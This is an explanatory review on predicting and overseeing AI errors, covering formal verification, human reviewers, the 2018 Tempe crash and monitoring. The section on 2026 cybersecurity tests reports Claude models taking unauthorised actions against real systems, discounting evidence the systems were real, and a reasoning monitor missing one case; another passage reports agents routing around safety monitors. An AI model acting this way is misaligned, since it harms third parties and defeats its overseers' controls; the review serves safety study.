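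*AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) extracts rules from labelled data instead. Each rule gives a range for every input and the output to expect within those ranges. To find the rules, it builds a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data where a split best separates the labels, and turns each final group into a rule. For a network that predicts the speed of a data connection from its recent speeds, people had written rules such as "if the speed has been rising steadily, it will keep rising". These covered about 39% of the test cases, and 90% of the covered cases fit them. The extracted rules covered nearly every case, but only 72% of the cases fit them.

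People could not write rules for tasks with more inputs. The mined rules were almost always right for detecting attacks on a computer network, a task with 78 inputs. For a radio task with 4,096 inputs, they covered every test case but were right for only 43% of them. An engineer who treated these rules as a specification would reject many correct outputs.

Jin and colleagues also give each rule a statistical guarantee. With N examples and a chosen error probability δ, the rule's true accuracy should be no more than

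√(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

below its measured accuracy. For 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, this is about 0.55 percentage points. But the calculation counts every input outside a rule's ranges as correct. A rule that applies to 1% of inputs and is wrong for half of those has an "accuracy" of 99.5%. This is why the rules for the radio task all passed the check on their guarantees even though most of the test cases disobeyed them. The guarantee also assumes that someone chose the rule before seeing the examples, whereas the program calculates it from the same examples that it used to write the rule.

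Mined rules can still help engineers find errors. Jin and colleagues checked a small network against their rules and found a case where the connection speed had been rising steadily but the network predicted a sharp drop. A person could then judge whether the network or the rule was wrong.

### Specifying the whole system instead

Engineers can sometimes state what a whole system must do even if they cannot specify one of its parts. For example, Seshia and colleagues suggest starting from the minimum distance a car must keep from other objects and working out what its pedestrian detector must do to maintain that distance.

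Suppose a car must never hit a stationary object in its lane. If it travels at speed v, takes t seconds to react and then slows down at a rate a, it needs a distance of

v·t + v² / (2a)

to stop. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, this is 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres. The detector must therefore report the object before the car is 26.25 metres away. It doesn't need to know whether the object is a pedestrian or a fallen branch. If fog reduces the detector's range to 15 metres, the same formula gives a maximum speed of about 39 km/h. The engineers have derived part of the car's operating envelope without specifying how the detector works.

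The result depends on assumptions about the surroundings. On ice, the car might slow down at only 1 metre per second squared and need 120 metres to stop from 54 km/h. Seshia and colleagues propose identifying such assumptions at the design stage and having the system check them while it runs. A car that measures its tyres' grip can slow down before it needs to brake hard.

A run-time monitor is a program that checks a stated condition while the system operates and hands control to a simpler fallback if the system is about to violate it. *Spec bugs* (Hollander, 2025) describes self-driving cars in which learned components do most of the perception, prediction and planning, alongside a rule-based monitor and backup system. Hollander is the chief technology officer of Foretellix, which sells tools for testing such vehicles. In the stopping example, the monitor could use radar to measure the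 distance to the nearest object and brake if that distance is less than the stopping distance. Engineers can specify and verify this small program even though they cannot specify the detector, so the monitor is a candidate for the near-perfection that Rushby's calculation requires.

A fallback needs to be safe whenever the monitor uses it. Braking hard is reasonable when an object blocks the lane, but not when the radar has mistaken a bridge for an obstacle on a busy motorway. The monitor must also act early enough for the fallback to work, which is easier when it checks a distance than when it checks the meaning of a translated contract.

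*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found run-time monitoring to be the most mature way to enforce safety rules on language models that act as agents. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65%. However, these monitors check single actions or short sequences, so they can miss an unsafe plan made up of actions that each look harmless.

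Blocking an action also doesn't complete the task. In a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents often found another unsafe route. For example, an agent that may not change a booking without the customer's permission might cancel it and make a new one. The reviewers call the loss of completed tasks the "verifier tax". This finding comes from a single study, and they rate the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low, so the loss could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

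### Guarantees about the outside world

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", a family of approaches that aims to prove much more than a stopping distance. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. These parts correspond closely to the environment, property and checking tool of ordinary formal verification, but the environment may be society or the human body. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the approach as a research priority but notes that suitable world models are still hard to build.

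Dickson objects, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. The engineers of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021 used a verification tool to guarantee that its software had no internal bugs, but they had no proof that it would land safely. About half of earlier Mars missions had failed, and one analysis attributed about 20% of the risk of failure to software. Eliminating every software failure would therefore have reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

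DNA synthesis machines became the main example in this dispute. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had proposed that such machines should come with proofs that they cannot produce anything dangerous. Dickson replies that predicting whether a new virus will harm people would require simulating the virus and the human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also have to start from detailed measurements of a particular body. Effects on human minds are even harder to predict. To prove that a chatbot's answer will not mislead anyone, the developers would have to know who will read it and where those readers will repeat it.

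Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects more generally that someone who accepts the proof still has to be persuaded that the world model matches the world, which becomes the difficult question. He would rather researchers spent the time asking directly what might go wrong and why. He also considers networks with billions of parameters far too large for current verification tools.

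Defenders answer that the critics have attacked a stronger claim than the one defenders make. One defender points out in a comment on Dickson's post that the proposals include machines that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. Checking a sequence against a list does not require simulating a body. Other defenders make the usual reply that engineers can design systems to be verifiable. They add that physicists know the laws that govern everyday matter, and that engineers have precise models of materials and fluids. But nobody can calculate the effects of a virus on a person from the laws of physics.

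In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark suggests a way to prove that what a neural network has learned is correct, despite the network's size. Researchers trained a network to add numbers, extracted the procedure it had learned as ordinary program code, and proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. This is an easy case because addition has an exact specification. *The Singapore Consensus* gives an example of where the approach might fail. A physicist who has discovered how to steer a rocket can usually write the method as a program, but cannot do the same for how they recognise their own mother.

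The defenders have a stronger case for narrow properties. Someone can prove that a machine's software refuses every sequence on a list, provided that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof. Dickson notes that a buyer can't easily check that it matches, because a defective part or a hidden change would not appear in the proof. Even if it does match, a dangerous sequence missing from the list would still get through, and nobody has a specification of "dangerous" that would include them all. Similarly, a programmer can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, but it is much harder to prove that its requests will never trigger an unknown fault in somebody else's server, because the proof would need a description of every server the program might reach.

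Learning the world model from data could make it easier to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes training models that tools can analyse formally, and measuring their error so that proofs can account for it. For example, if a model predicts a car's position to within half a metre, engineers can guarantee a gap of one metre by proving that the predicted gap is always at least one and a half metres. This works only if the half-metre limit also holds in unusual situations. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) warns that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe, because errors can also come from its observations, its memory, or the way a planner uses its predictions.

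Bensalem and colleagues do not expect any learned model to be perfect for a real task, so they propose statistical guarantees about components and a formal method for combining these into a guarantee about the whole system. These guarantees have the same limits as other test results.

### Proving the wrong statement

Even a correct proof about an accurate model can be useless if the specification is wrong. Hollander calls such an error a spec bug, "a failure of the stated requirements to capture what we actually want". In one case, a delivery robot stood still and blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the pavement. The robot had not hit anything or driven too fast. Hollander suspects that nobody had thought a robot could be unsafe by doing nothing. A proof that the robot always kept its distance from moving people would not have prevented this.

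Errors in specifications are older than machine learning. A military targeting device reset its coordinates to its own position after a battery change, and soldiers using it called in an air strike on themselves. The reset may have seemed harmless to whoever specified it. In computer security, where formal verification is common, the Spectre and Meltdown weaknesses in processors remained hidden for about 20 years. They let attackers infer secret data from traces left in the processor's cache. A proof about a program's output does not cover such leaks.

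These errors are obvious once someone has found them, but nobody can list them all beforehand. Reusing a specification creates more. Hollander gives the example of a car that crosses from a country that drives on the left into one that drives on the right, where a rule such as "keep to the left" is wrong even though it may have been correct in every earlier test.

Hollander recommends finding spec bugs by simulating many situations that randomly combine several risks, such as bad weather, a broken sensor and another driver's mistake. A self-driving car from the company Cruise collided with a fire engine that was driving on the wrong side of the road and running a red light. Engineers can easily think of either event alone, but they are less likely to write a requirement for both together. They can also generalise from a bug they have found. After the robot incident, they might ask where else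 a stationary vehicle could cause harm and test it in the path of a flood or at a hospital entrance. Engineers still have to choose which signs of trouble the simulator checks for, such as near misses, so it may not flag a new kind of harm.

### When AI writes the specification and the proof

Formal proofs used to take so much expert work that engineers wrote them only for the most critical programs. AI models now write machine-checked proofs, including proofs of research-level mathematics. A developer does not have to trust the model that wrote a proof, because a small program checks every step and rejects the proof if it finds a mistake.

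The checker can confirm that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is the right one. Suppose a developer asks a model for a program that sorts numbers, with a specification and a proof. The model's specification requires only that no number in the output be smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the checker will accept a correct proof that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the input. A programmer would probably notice this omission, but few people could say what is missing from a formal specification of a good patient summary.

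Dantas and colleagues identify this translation from ordinary language as the main bottleneck in verifying AI agents. On one benchmark, language models translated task descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Far more were valid expressions in that language, so a tool could have processed them without reporting an error. A safety proof based on one of these translations would be about the wrong task roughly two times out of three. Newer models may do better.

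Asking a second model to translate the same requirement would catch some mistakes, but models often make the same errors. A developer can also test the specification. If nurses mark 100 patient summaries as unacceptable and 50 of them satisfy the specification, it is too weak. This brings back the test oracle problem, because someone must first decide which summaries are unacceptable. The test also reveals only the kinds of error that those summaries contain.

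Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental and that better tools will not remove them. Part of the argument is a proof that even simplified forms of checking meaning are NP-complete. Much like Rice's theorem, that result concerns the hardest cases and does not rule out useful specifications for particular systems. The greater difficulty is that people often don't know what to require until they see a result they dislike.

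As proofs become easier to produce, much of the work should therefore shift from proving properties to choosing them. Dickson had expected AI to help more with proofs than with modelling and specification, and the translation results are consistent with this. Hollander sees a similar change in engineering. As AI writes more of the code, he expects most of the remaining work to be finding failures, deciding whether the code or the specification is at fault, and correcting it. He reports that test engineers prefer to keep requirements as readable scenarios with comments, because they trust these more than logical formulas or prompts.

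This change still helps engineers. Properties that once took too much work to prove, such as a limit on how often an agent may retry a payment, become worth proving. When an unexpected failure reveals a missing requirement, engineers can also add it and recheck the whole system more quickly. But they learn of the requirement only after the failure, so faster proofs help prevent similar failures later but do not help predict the first one.

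## Does adding a person make errors more predictable?

When nobody can fully specify what a system should do, organisations often have a person check its work. A hospital might ask a nurse to review every urgency rating before anyone acts on it, and a car company might put a driver behind the wheel of a self-driving car. The person and the machine then form a hybrid system, and the errors that matter are those that get past both.

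Forecasting the errors of a human–AI team requires knowing the AI's error rate, which of its errors the person will notice, how often the person will replace a right answer with a wrong one, and whether people become less careful when a machine does most of the work.

### Can people learn when an AI fails?

A nurse who knew exactly which patients a triage model misjudged could safely accept its ratings for all the others. *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong its "error boundary". The paper uses a game to study how people learn this boundary. In the game, an AI called Marvin inspects objects on an assembly line for defects.

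For each object, players could accept Marvin's verdict or press a button to get the right answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting a right verdict, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for pressing the button. Accepting a verdict therefore made money on average only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers had generated the rule for defects at random, so players couldn't judge the objects themselves and could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

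On average, players improved with practice. In one game, Marvin was wrong about all small circles. One player first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and needed about 45 rounds to work out that colour didn't matter. Players scored higher when Marvin's errors followed one rule, such as "red squares", than when they followed two, such as "red squares and small circles". Scores generally fell when the objects had more visible features. Errors were also easier to learn when Marvin failed on every object of a certain kind rather than only some.

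The game was easier than most real work. Players got feedback after every choice, whereas a nurse who sends a patient home may never hear what happened. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove careless ones, which probably made people look better at learning than they are. Marvin also never changed, but developers update real systems, and an updated system may fail on cases that the old version got right. Its users then have to learn the boundary again.

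Users who know when an AI will fail can sometimes prevent errors as well as catch them. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which researchers had rigged an AI teammate to stop attacking in certain situations, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Players who understood this could lure enemies away from that corner. The paper suggests that a simple, consistent AI may be a better teammate than a more capable one whose failures are hard to understand.

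### Judging a language model from a few answers

People can ask a language model about almost anything, so they usually have to guess its error boundary from a few answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked participants how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and then asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks.

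For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's estimate for the other. The changes were fairly predictable. A small language model trained on the data predicted which pairs would produce them with an AUROC of 0.81. It predicted that people were more likely to change their estimate after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

People can generalise consistently and still be wrong. For example, participants who saw a model calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but Meta's Llama 2 got the economics question right and the arithmetic question wrong.

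Vafa and colleagues then compared these predicted human estimates with the real answers of eight models. GPT-4 did best for a user who would rely on a model whenever it seemed more likely to be right than wrong. For a user who required 99% confidence, GPT-4 did worst, scoring 0.379 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.392 for the much weaker Alpaca. The difference is small, all eight models are now old, and the human estimates came from the trained predictor, not from people who had used these models.

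Even without this result, a more capable model can leave its users with more errors. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users of the first model soon learn to ask it only for arithmetic, and it is always right. Users of the second see it do multivariable calculus and assume it can do all three. If they ask for each equally often, a third of its answers are wrong. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that productivity depends on both a model's average quality and whether users can find the tasks it does reliably.

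People may make these mistakes partly because they expect AI to behave like a person. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted the choices GPT-4o would make on behalf of a user. Their average predictions were much closer to what other people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

If people expect AI to fail the way a person does, errors on easy tasks should put them off more than errors on hard ones, because a person who fails an easy task will probably fail harder ones too. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 people in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, which were either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it produced the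 right diagram. The average bid was 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The number of failures affected the bids only slightly. A participant who expected the tool to keep failing at the observed rate and wanted to maximise average winnings would have bid 45 cents after seeing one failure in ten, 35 after three and 25 after five. The actual averages were 27, 24 and 21 cents. The low bids may partly reflect caution, since participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves and may have doubted that they could. But the average bid fell by only 6 cents as the number of failures rose from one to five.

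Experts can predict a model's errors better than the model itself can. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether language models could predict the results of scientific experiments. Experts rated how difficult and how feasible each prediction was, and their ratings tracked the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did. This fits the 2024 study of 32 models described earlier, in which human expectations of difficulty predicted errors well.

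Users may also misjudge an answer because they can't see how confident the model is in it. Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared models' confidence with users' confidence in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Users' confidence was generally less well calibrated than the models' and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed for all three models tested when the researchers chose explanations that reflected the model's confidence. This helps only if the model's confidence shows which answers are wrong, and *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) points out that even well-calibrated confidence may not show this.

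### Which errors a reviewer misses

Suppose the triage model gets 5% of ratings wrong, and a nurse reviews every rating. Easy cases make up 80% of all cases. The nurse catches 90% of the model's errors on easy cases and 40% of its errors on hard ones. The number of errors that remain depends on how the model's errors are split between easy and hard cases. The table gives each number as a share of all patients.

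| | Errors spread evenly | 80% of errors on hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors on easy cases | 4% | 1% |
| Model's errors on hard cases | 1% | 4% |
| Errors the nurse misses on easy cases | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Errors the nurse misses on hard cases | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Total errors that remain | 1.0% | 2.5% |

The model is equally accurate in both columns and the nurse is equally skilled, but two and a half times as many errors remain in the second, because she catches 80% of the model's errors in the first column and only 50% in the second. A hospital that measured her catch rate on randomly chosen cases and multiplied the model's error rate by the share she misses would forecast that 1% of cases end in error. That forecast is too low if she and the model tend to make errors on the same patients. Multiplying failure rates also gives too low a forecast for separately written programs that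 fail on the same inputs. The second column is probably more realistic for language models, since their errors tend to become more common as questions get harder for people.

Reviewers also introduce errors. If the nurse wrongly changes 2% of the model's right ratings, she adds errors for 1.9% of patients. The total in the second column is then 4.4%, so her review of every patient lowers the error rate by only 0.6 percentage points. If she wrongly changed 3% of the right ratings, the total would be about 5.4%, which is higher than the model's error rate without her review.

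### Do people and AI do better together?

Experiments have often found this last result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, the paper used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

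Human–AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average team would beat about 74% of people working alone. But teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). If only performance mattered, it would usually have been better to let the stronger of the two work alone.

The results depended heavily on whether the people or the AI were stronger. When people were better than the AI, teams outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, teams did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Teams also did worse when choosing among fixed options (g = −0.27). They did better when creating something, such as text or images (g = 0.19), but that gain rested on only 34 results and could be due to chance.

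In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People classified 81% of bird pictures correctly alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer.

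If the person's errors and the AI's were independent, a team that always picked the right answer when either member had it would be right about 95% of the time for birds and 88% for reviews. The bird teams came close to this limit. The review teams could also have gained a lot from combining their answers, but they did not know which answer to trust.

Newer AI has not removed the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis in October for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human–AI teams again beat people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The second estimate uses only 171 results, because most studies had not tested the AI by itself. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, although a second AI agent from another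 model family largely agreed with the first.

Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Dividing the work may not be the cause, since the experiments also differed in other ways. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned separate parts in advance, too few to tell whether doing so helps.

The averages don't predict well how a particular team will do. In the 2026 analysis, about 93% of the variation among results reflected real differences between the experiments, such as their tasks and participants, rather than chance. A hospital can expect a nurse with AI to do better than a nurse without it, but it would have to test its own nurses to learn by how much, or whether a nurse with AI does better than the AI alone.

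### Why reviewers stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without sufficient checking. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people did a simulated flight task with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. They did worse at monitoring than people with no aid. Some missed events because the aid had not flagged them. Others followed its advice when their instruments, which they knew to be reliable, showed it was wrong.

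A related problem is automation complacency, in which people stop watching a system closely because it rarely fails. Suppose developers improve the triage model so that it gets 2% of ratings wrong instead of 5%. The nurse finds so few errors that she checks less carefully, and her catch rate falls from 80% to 50%. After her check, 1% of ratings are still wrong, the same as before the improvement. Assuming that she would still catch 80% of errors would have given a forecast of 0.4%.

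People can also trust a system too little. Some abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a small mistake that they would have forgiven in a human adviser. A forecaster therefore can't assume that people in every workplace will err in the same direction.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why an operator's job can become harder as the machine improves. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must also take over when the automation fails. Failures tend to happen in unusual and difficult situations. But skills fade without practice, and an operator who has only been watching may not know what the system has just been doing. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems, which need human help least often, may require the most investment in training.

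### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's experimental self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

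The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched several times between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and whenever the label changed, it ignored her earlier positions. It therefore kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or moving along the next lane. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

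At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software calculated that a collision was imminent, but it held back from braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was also meant to give the driver time to take over, but the software gave no alert when it began. After the delay, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg within its braking limit. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard merely to reduce the force of a crash, so the software sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The impact came 0.2 seconds later, at 39 miles per hour.

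Uber was relying on Vasquez to prevent such a crash, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

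Uber had removed other safeguards. About five months before the crash, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. Uber also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while its own software was driving, partly because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its equipment switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

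Uber could have predicted this kind of failure, though nobody could have predicted this particular crash. Its operators had occasionally met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and its training covered them. Researchers had known for decades that people are poor at monitoring automation, especially when it rarely fails. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and found that Uber had done too little to counter it. Multiplying the software's failure rate by that of an alert driver would have greatly underestimated the risk.

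After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brake even if braking could only reduce the impact. Uber also kept Volvo's safety systems on, put a second operator back in each car, and added a camera system that sounded an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a website that analyses the crash, argues that this blames her too much. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020. *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (Billeaud and Snow, 2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and that a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised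 probation. The question of whether such operators should be legally responsible is separate from whether anyone could have predicted that they would stop watching.

### The cybersecurity tests of 2026

In Tempe, the person failed to correct the machine's error, whereas in a series of tests in 2026, people made the first error and AI models failed to respond safely to it. Anthropic was testing the hacking skills of its Claude models with exercises in which a model has to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of information. Each model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, the models did have internet access. Several of them then gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

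Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three such incidents. Nobody had properly checked the machines' internet access before the tests or monitored the tests as they ran. Anthropic discovered the incidents only after a similar case disclosed by OpenAI prompted it to review about 141,000 past test runs. The earliest of the three dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything. The review missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August.

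The models responded differently to evidence that their surroundings were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that its target was a real company. But the company shared the fictional target's name, and the model assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It later recognised the mistake and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the record, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by luck.

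Claude Mythos 5 caused Anthropic the most concern. It published harmful software that 15 outside systems ran. Early in its reasoning, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier history, they were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. In other reruns, Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might cause harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

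In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour, because the models' reasoning described the internet as simulated. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) revised this view, stating that the company should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It identified two faults in the models: a tendency to discount evidence that the systems were real, and a willingness to risk harm to complete a task. Correct isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, and a more cautious model might have prevented them too.

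This combination made the failure hard to predict from either part alone. The configuration error would have done little harm with a model that stopped at the first sign of a real target, and the models' recklessness would have done little harm in a sealed test. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted limits. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The failure was common under these conditions, so a small test would have found it if anyone had thought to create them. The reconstruction was a simulation, so these rates may not apply to real systems.

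A second AI system might not have helped. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event. The monitor caught the other incidents but missed the Mythos 5 one, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Newer monitors designed to block harmful actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour.

Configuring a system correctly does not guarantee that it will take only authorised actions either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the testers deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet and it took unauthorised actions there.

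### Looking for hazards in the whole system

The car in Tempe reported no sensor or system faults. Its software mostly followed its design in the last seconds before the crash, so an engineer who looked only for broken parts would have found little wrong. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding dangers that come from how a system's parts interact. Nancy Leveson, co-author of the 1986 experiment on separately written programs, developed it from the idea that accidents result from inadequate control as well as from broken components.

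The analysis has four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a car coming too close to a pedestrian. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback each controller receives. At Uber, managers controlled the operators through rules and training, the operator could override the software, and the software controlled the brakes. The feedback included videos of the operators for the managers, a view of the road for the operator, and sensor data for the software.

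In the third step, the analysts ask how each control action could be unsafe. STPA has four standard possibilities, shown here for the car's brakes.

| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not provided when needed | The car doesn't brake for a pedestrian |
| Provided when it causes a hazard | The car brakes hard for a false alarm, and the car behind hits it |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car brakes only after a one-second delay |
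| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The car releases the brakes before the pedestrian has crossed |

Finally, the analysts look for reasons why each unsafe action might occur. Often, the controller has a false picture of the situation. For example, the delay in braking was supposed to let the operator take over, but the software didn't alert her when the delay began. An analyst who traced the feedback to the operator could have asked how she would know that she had to act. The analyst could also have asked how managers knew that operators were watching the road, since managers rarely checked. In the cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's instructions to the models depended on the machines being offline, but nobody received feedback showing whether they were.

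STPA gives analysts a systematic way to ask these questions before an accident. They don't need a formal specification of everything the system should do, but they have to agree on what must not happen. The method predicts kinds of failure, not how often they will occur, and analysts can miss a hazard if their diagram leaves out a connection. For example, an analyst who believed that the test machines were offline might have left the internet out of the diagram.

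### When human oversight works

Human oversight works best when the person can contribute something the AI lacks. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who knows that a patient does not take prescribed medicine, when the electronic record doesn't mention it. The bird experiment shows that people who are good at the task can also improve on an AI given exactly the same information. Developers can help by testing a system on different kinds of cases and telling users where it tends to fail, as *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes.

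A person may be more useful doing part of the work than reviewing all of it. In the second column of the reviewer example, the model gets 20% of hard cases wrong. Suppose the nurse gets only 10% of them wrong when she rates these patients herself without seeing the model's answer. If the hospital gives her the hard cases and accepts the model's ratings for the rest, 2% of all patients get a wrong rating from her and 1% get one from the model. The total is 3%, compared with 4.4% when she reviewed every rating and wrongly changed 2% of the right ones. She also sees only a fifth as many patients. This requires some way to identify the hard cases beforehand, such as an assessor, and it works only if she is better at them than the model.

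Oversight also has to come in time. A nurse can correct a rating before the patient leaves, but a driver may have only a second or two. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) observes that people often have to correct an AI agent's action after it has changed something real. An organisation can make the agent wait for approval before it deletes a file or sends a payment. But if the agent asks too often, people may start to approve everything without reading it.

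An organisation can measure whether reviewers are still paying attention. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether staff notice them. The hospital could likewise add wrong ratings to the nurse's queue and remove them before anyone acts on them. These planted errors should resemble the model's real errors, or her catch rate will be misleading. If she caught 40 of 100 planted errors on hard cases, the hospital could estimate her catch rate for such cases at 40%, give or take about 10 percentage points. Planted errors also give her more to find, which may help her stay alert when the model is rarely wrong.

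## How should predictability affect the decision to deploy?

A hospital that has measured its triage model's errors and how often its nurse catches them still has to decide whether to use the model, and for which patients. That decision depends on whether people can predict the errors, as well as on the error rate. A system that fails often can be safe to use if people know where it fails and can do something else in those cases. Even a more accurate system can be dangerous if people can't predict its rare errors.

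### Defining the operating envelope

An operating envelope, such as the straight roads for the imaginary car A, has a formal definition in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, which calls it a "validity envelope". Let E be the cases that people expect to meet in use, with their frequencies, and let E′ be some part of E. A predictor p̂ gives each case a probability of success, and L is the prediction loss, such as the Brier score. E′ qualifies if

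average predicted success over E′ ≥ ω

average loss L over E′ ≤ σ

Whoever deploys the system chooses ω (omega), the lowest acceptable success rate, and σ (sigma), the largest acceptable prediction loss. The operating envelope is the largest part of E that meets both thresholds.

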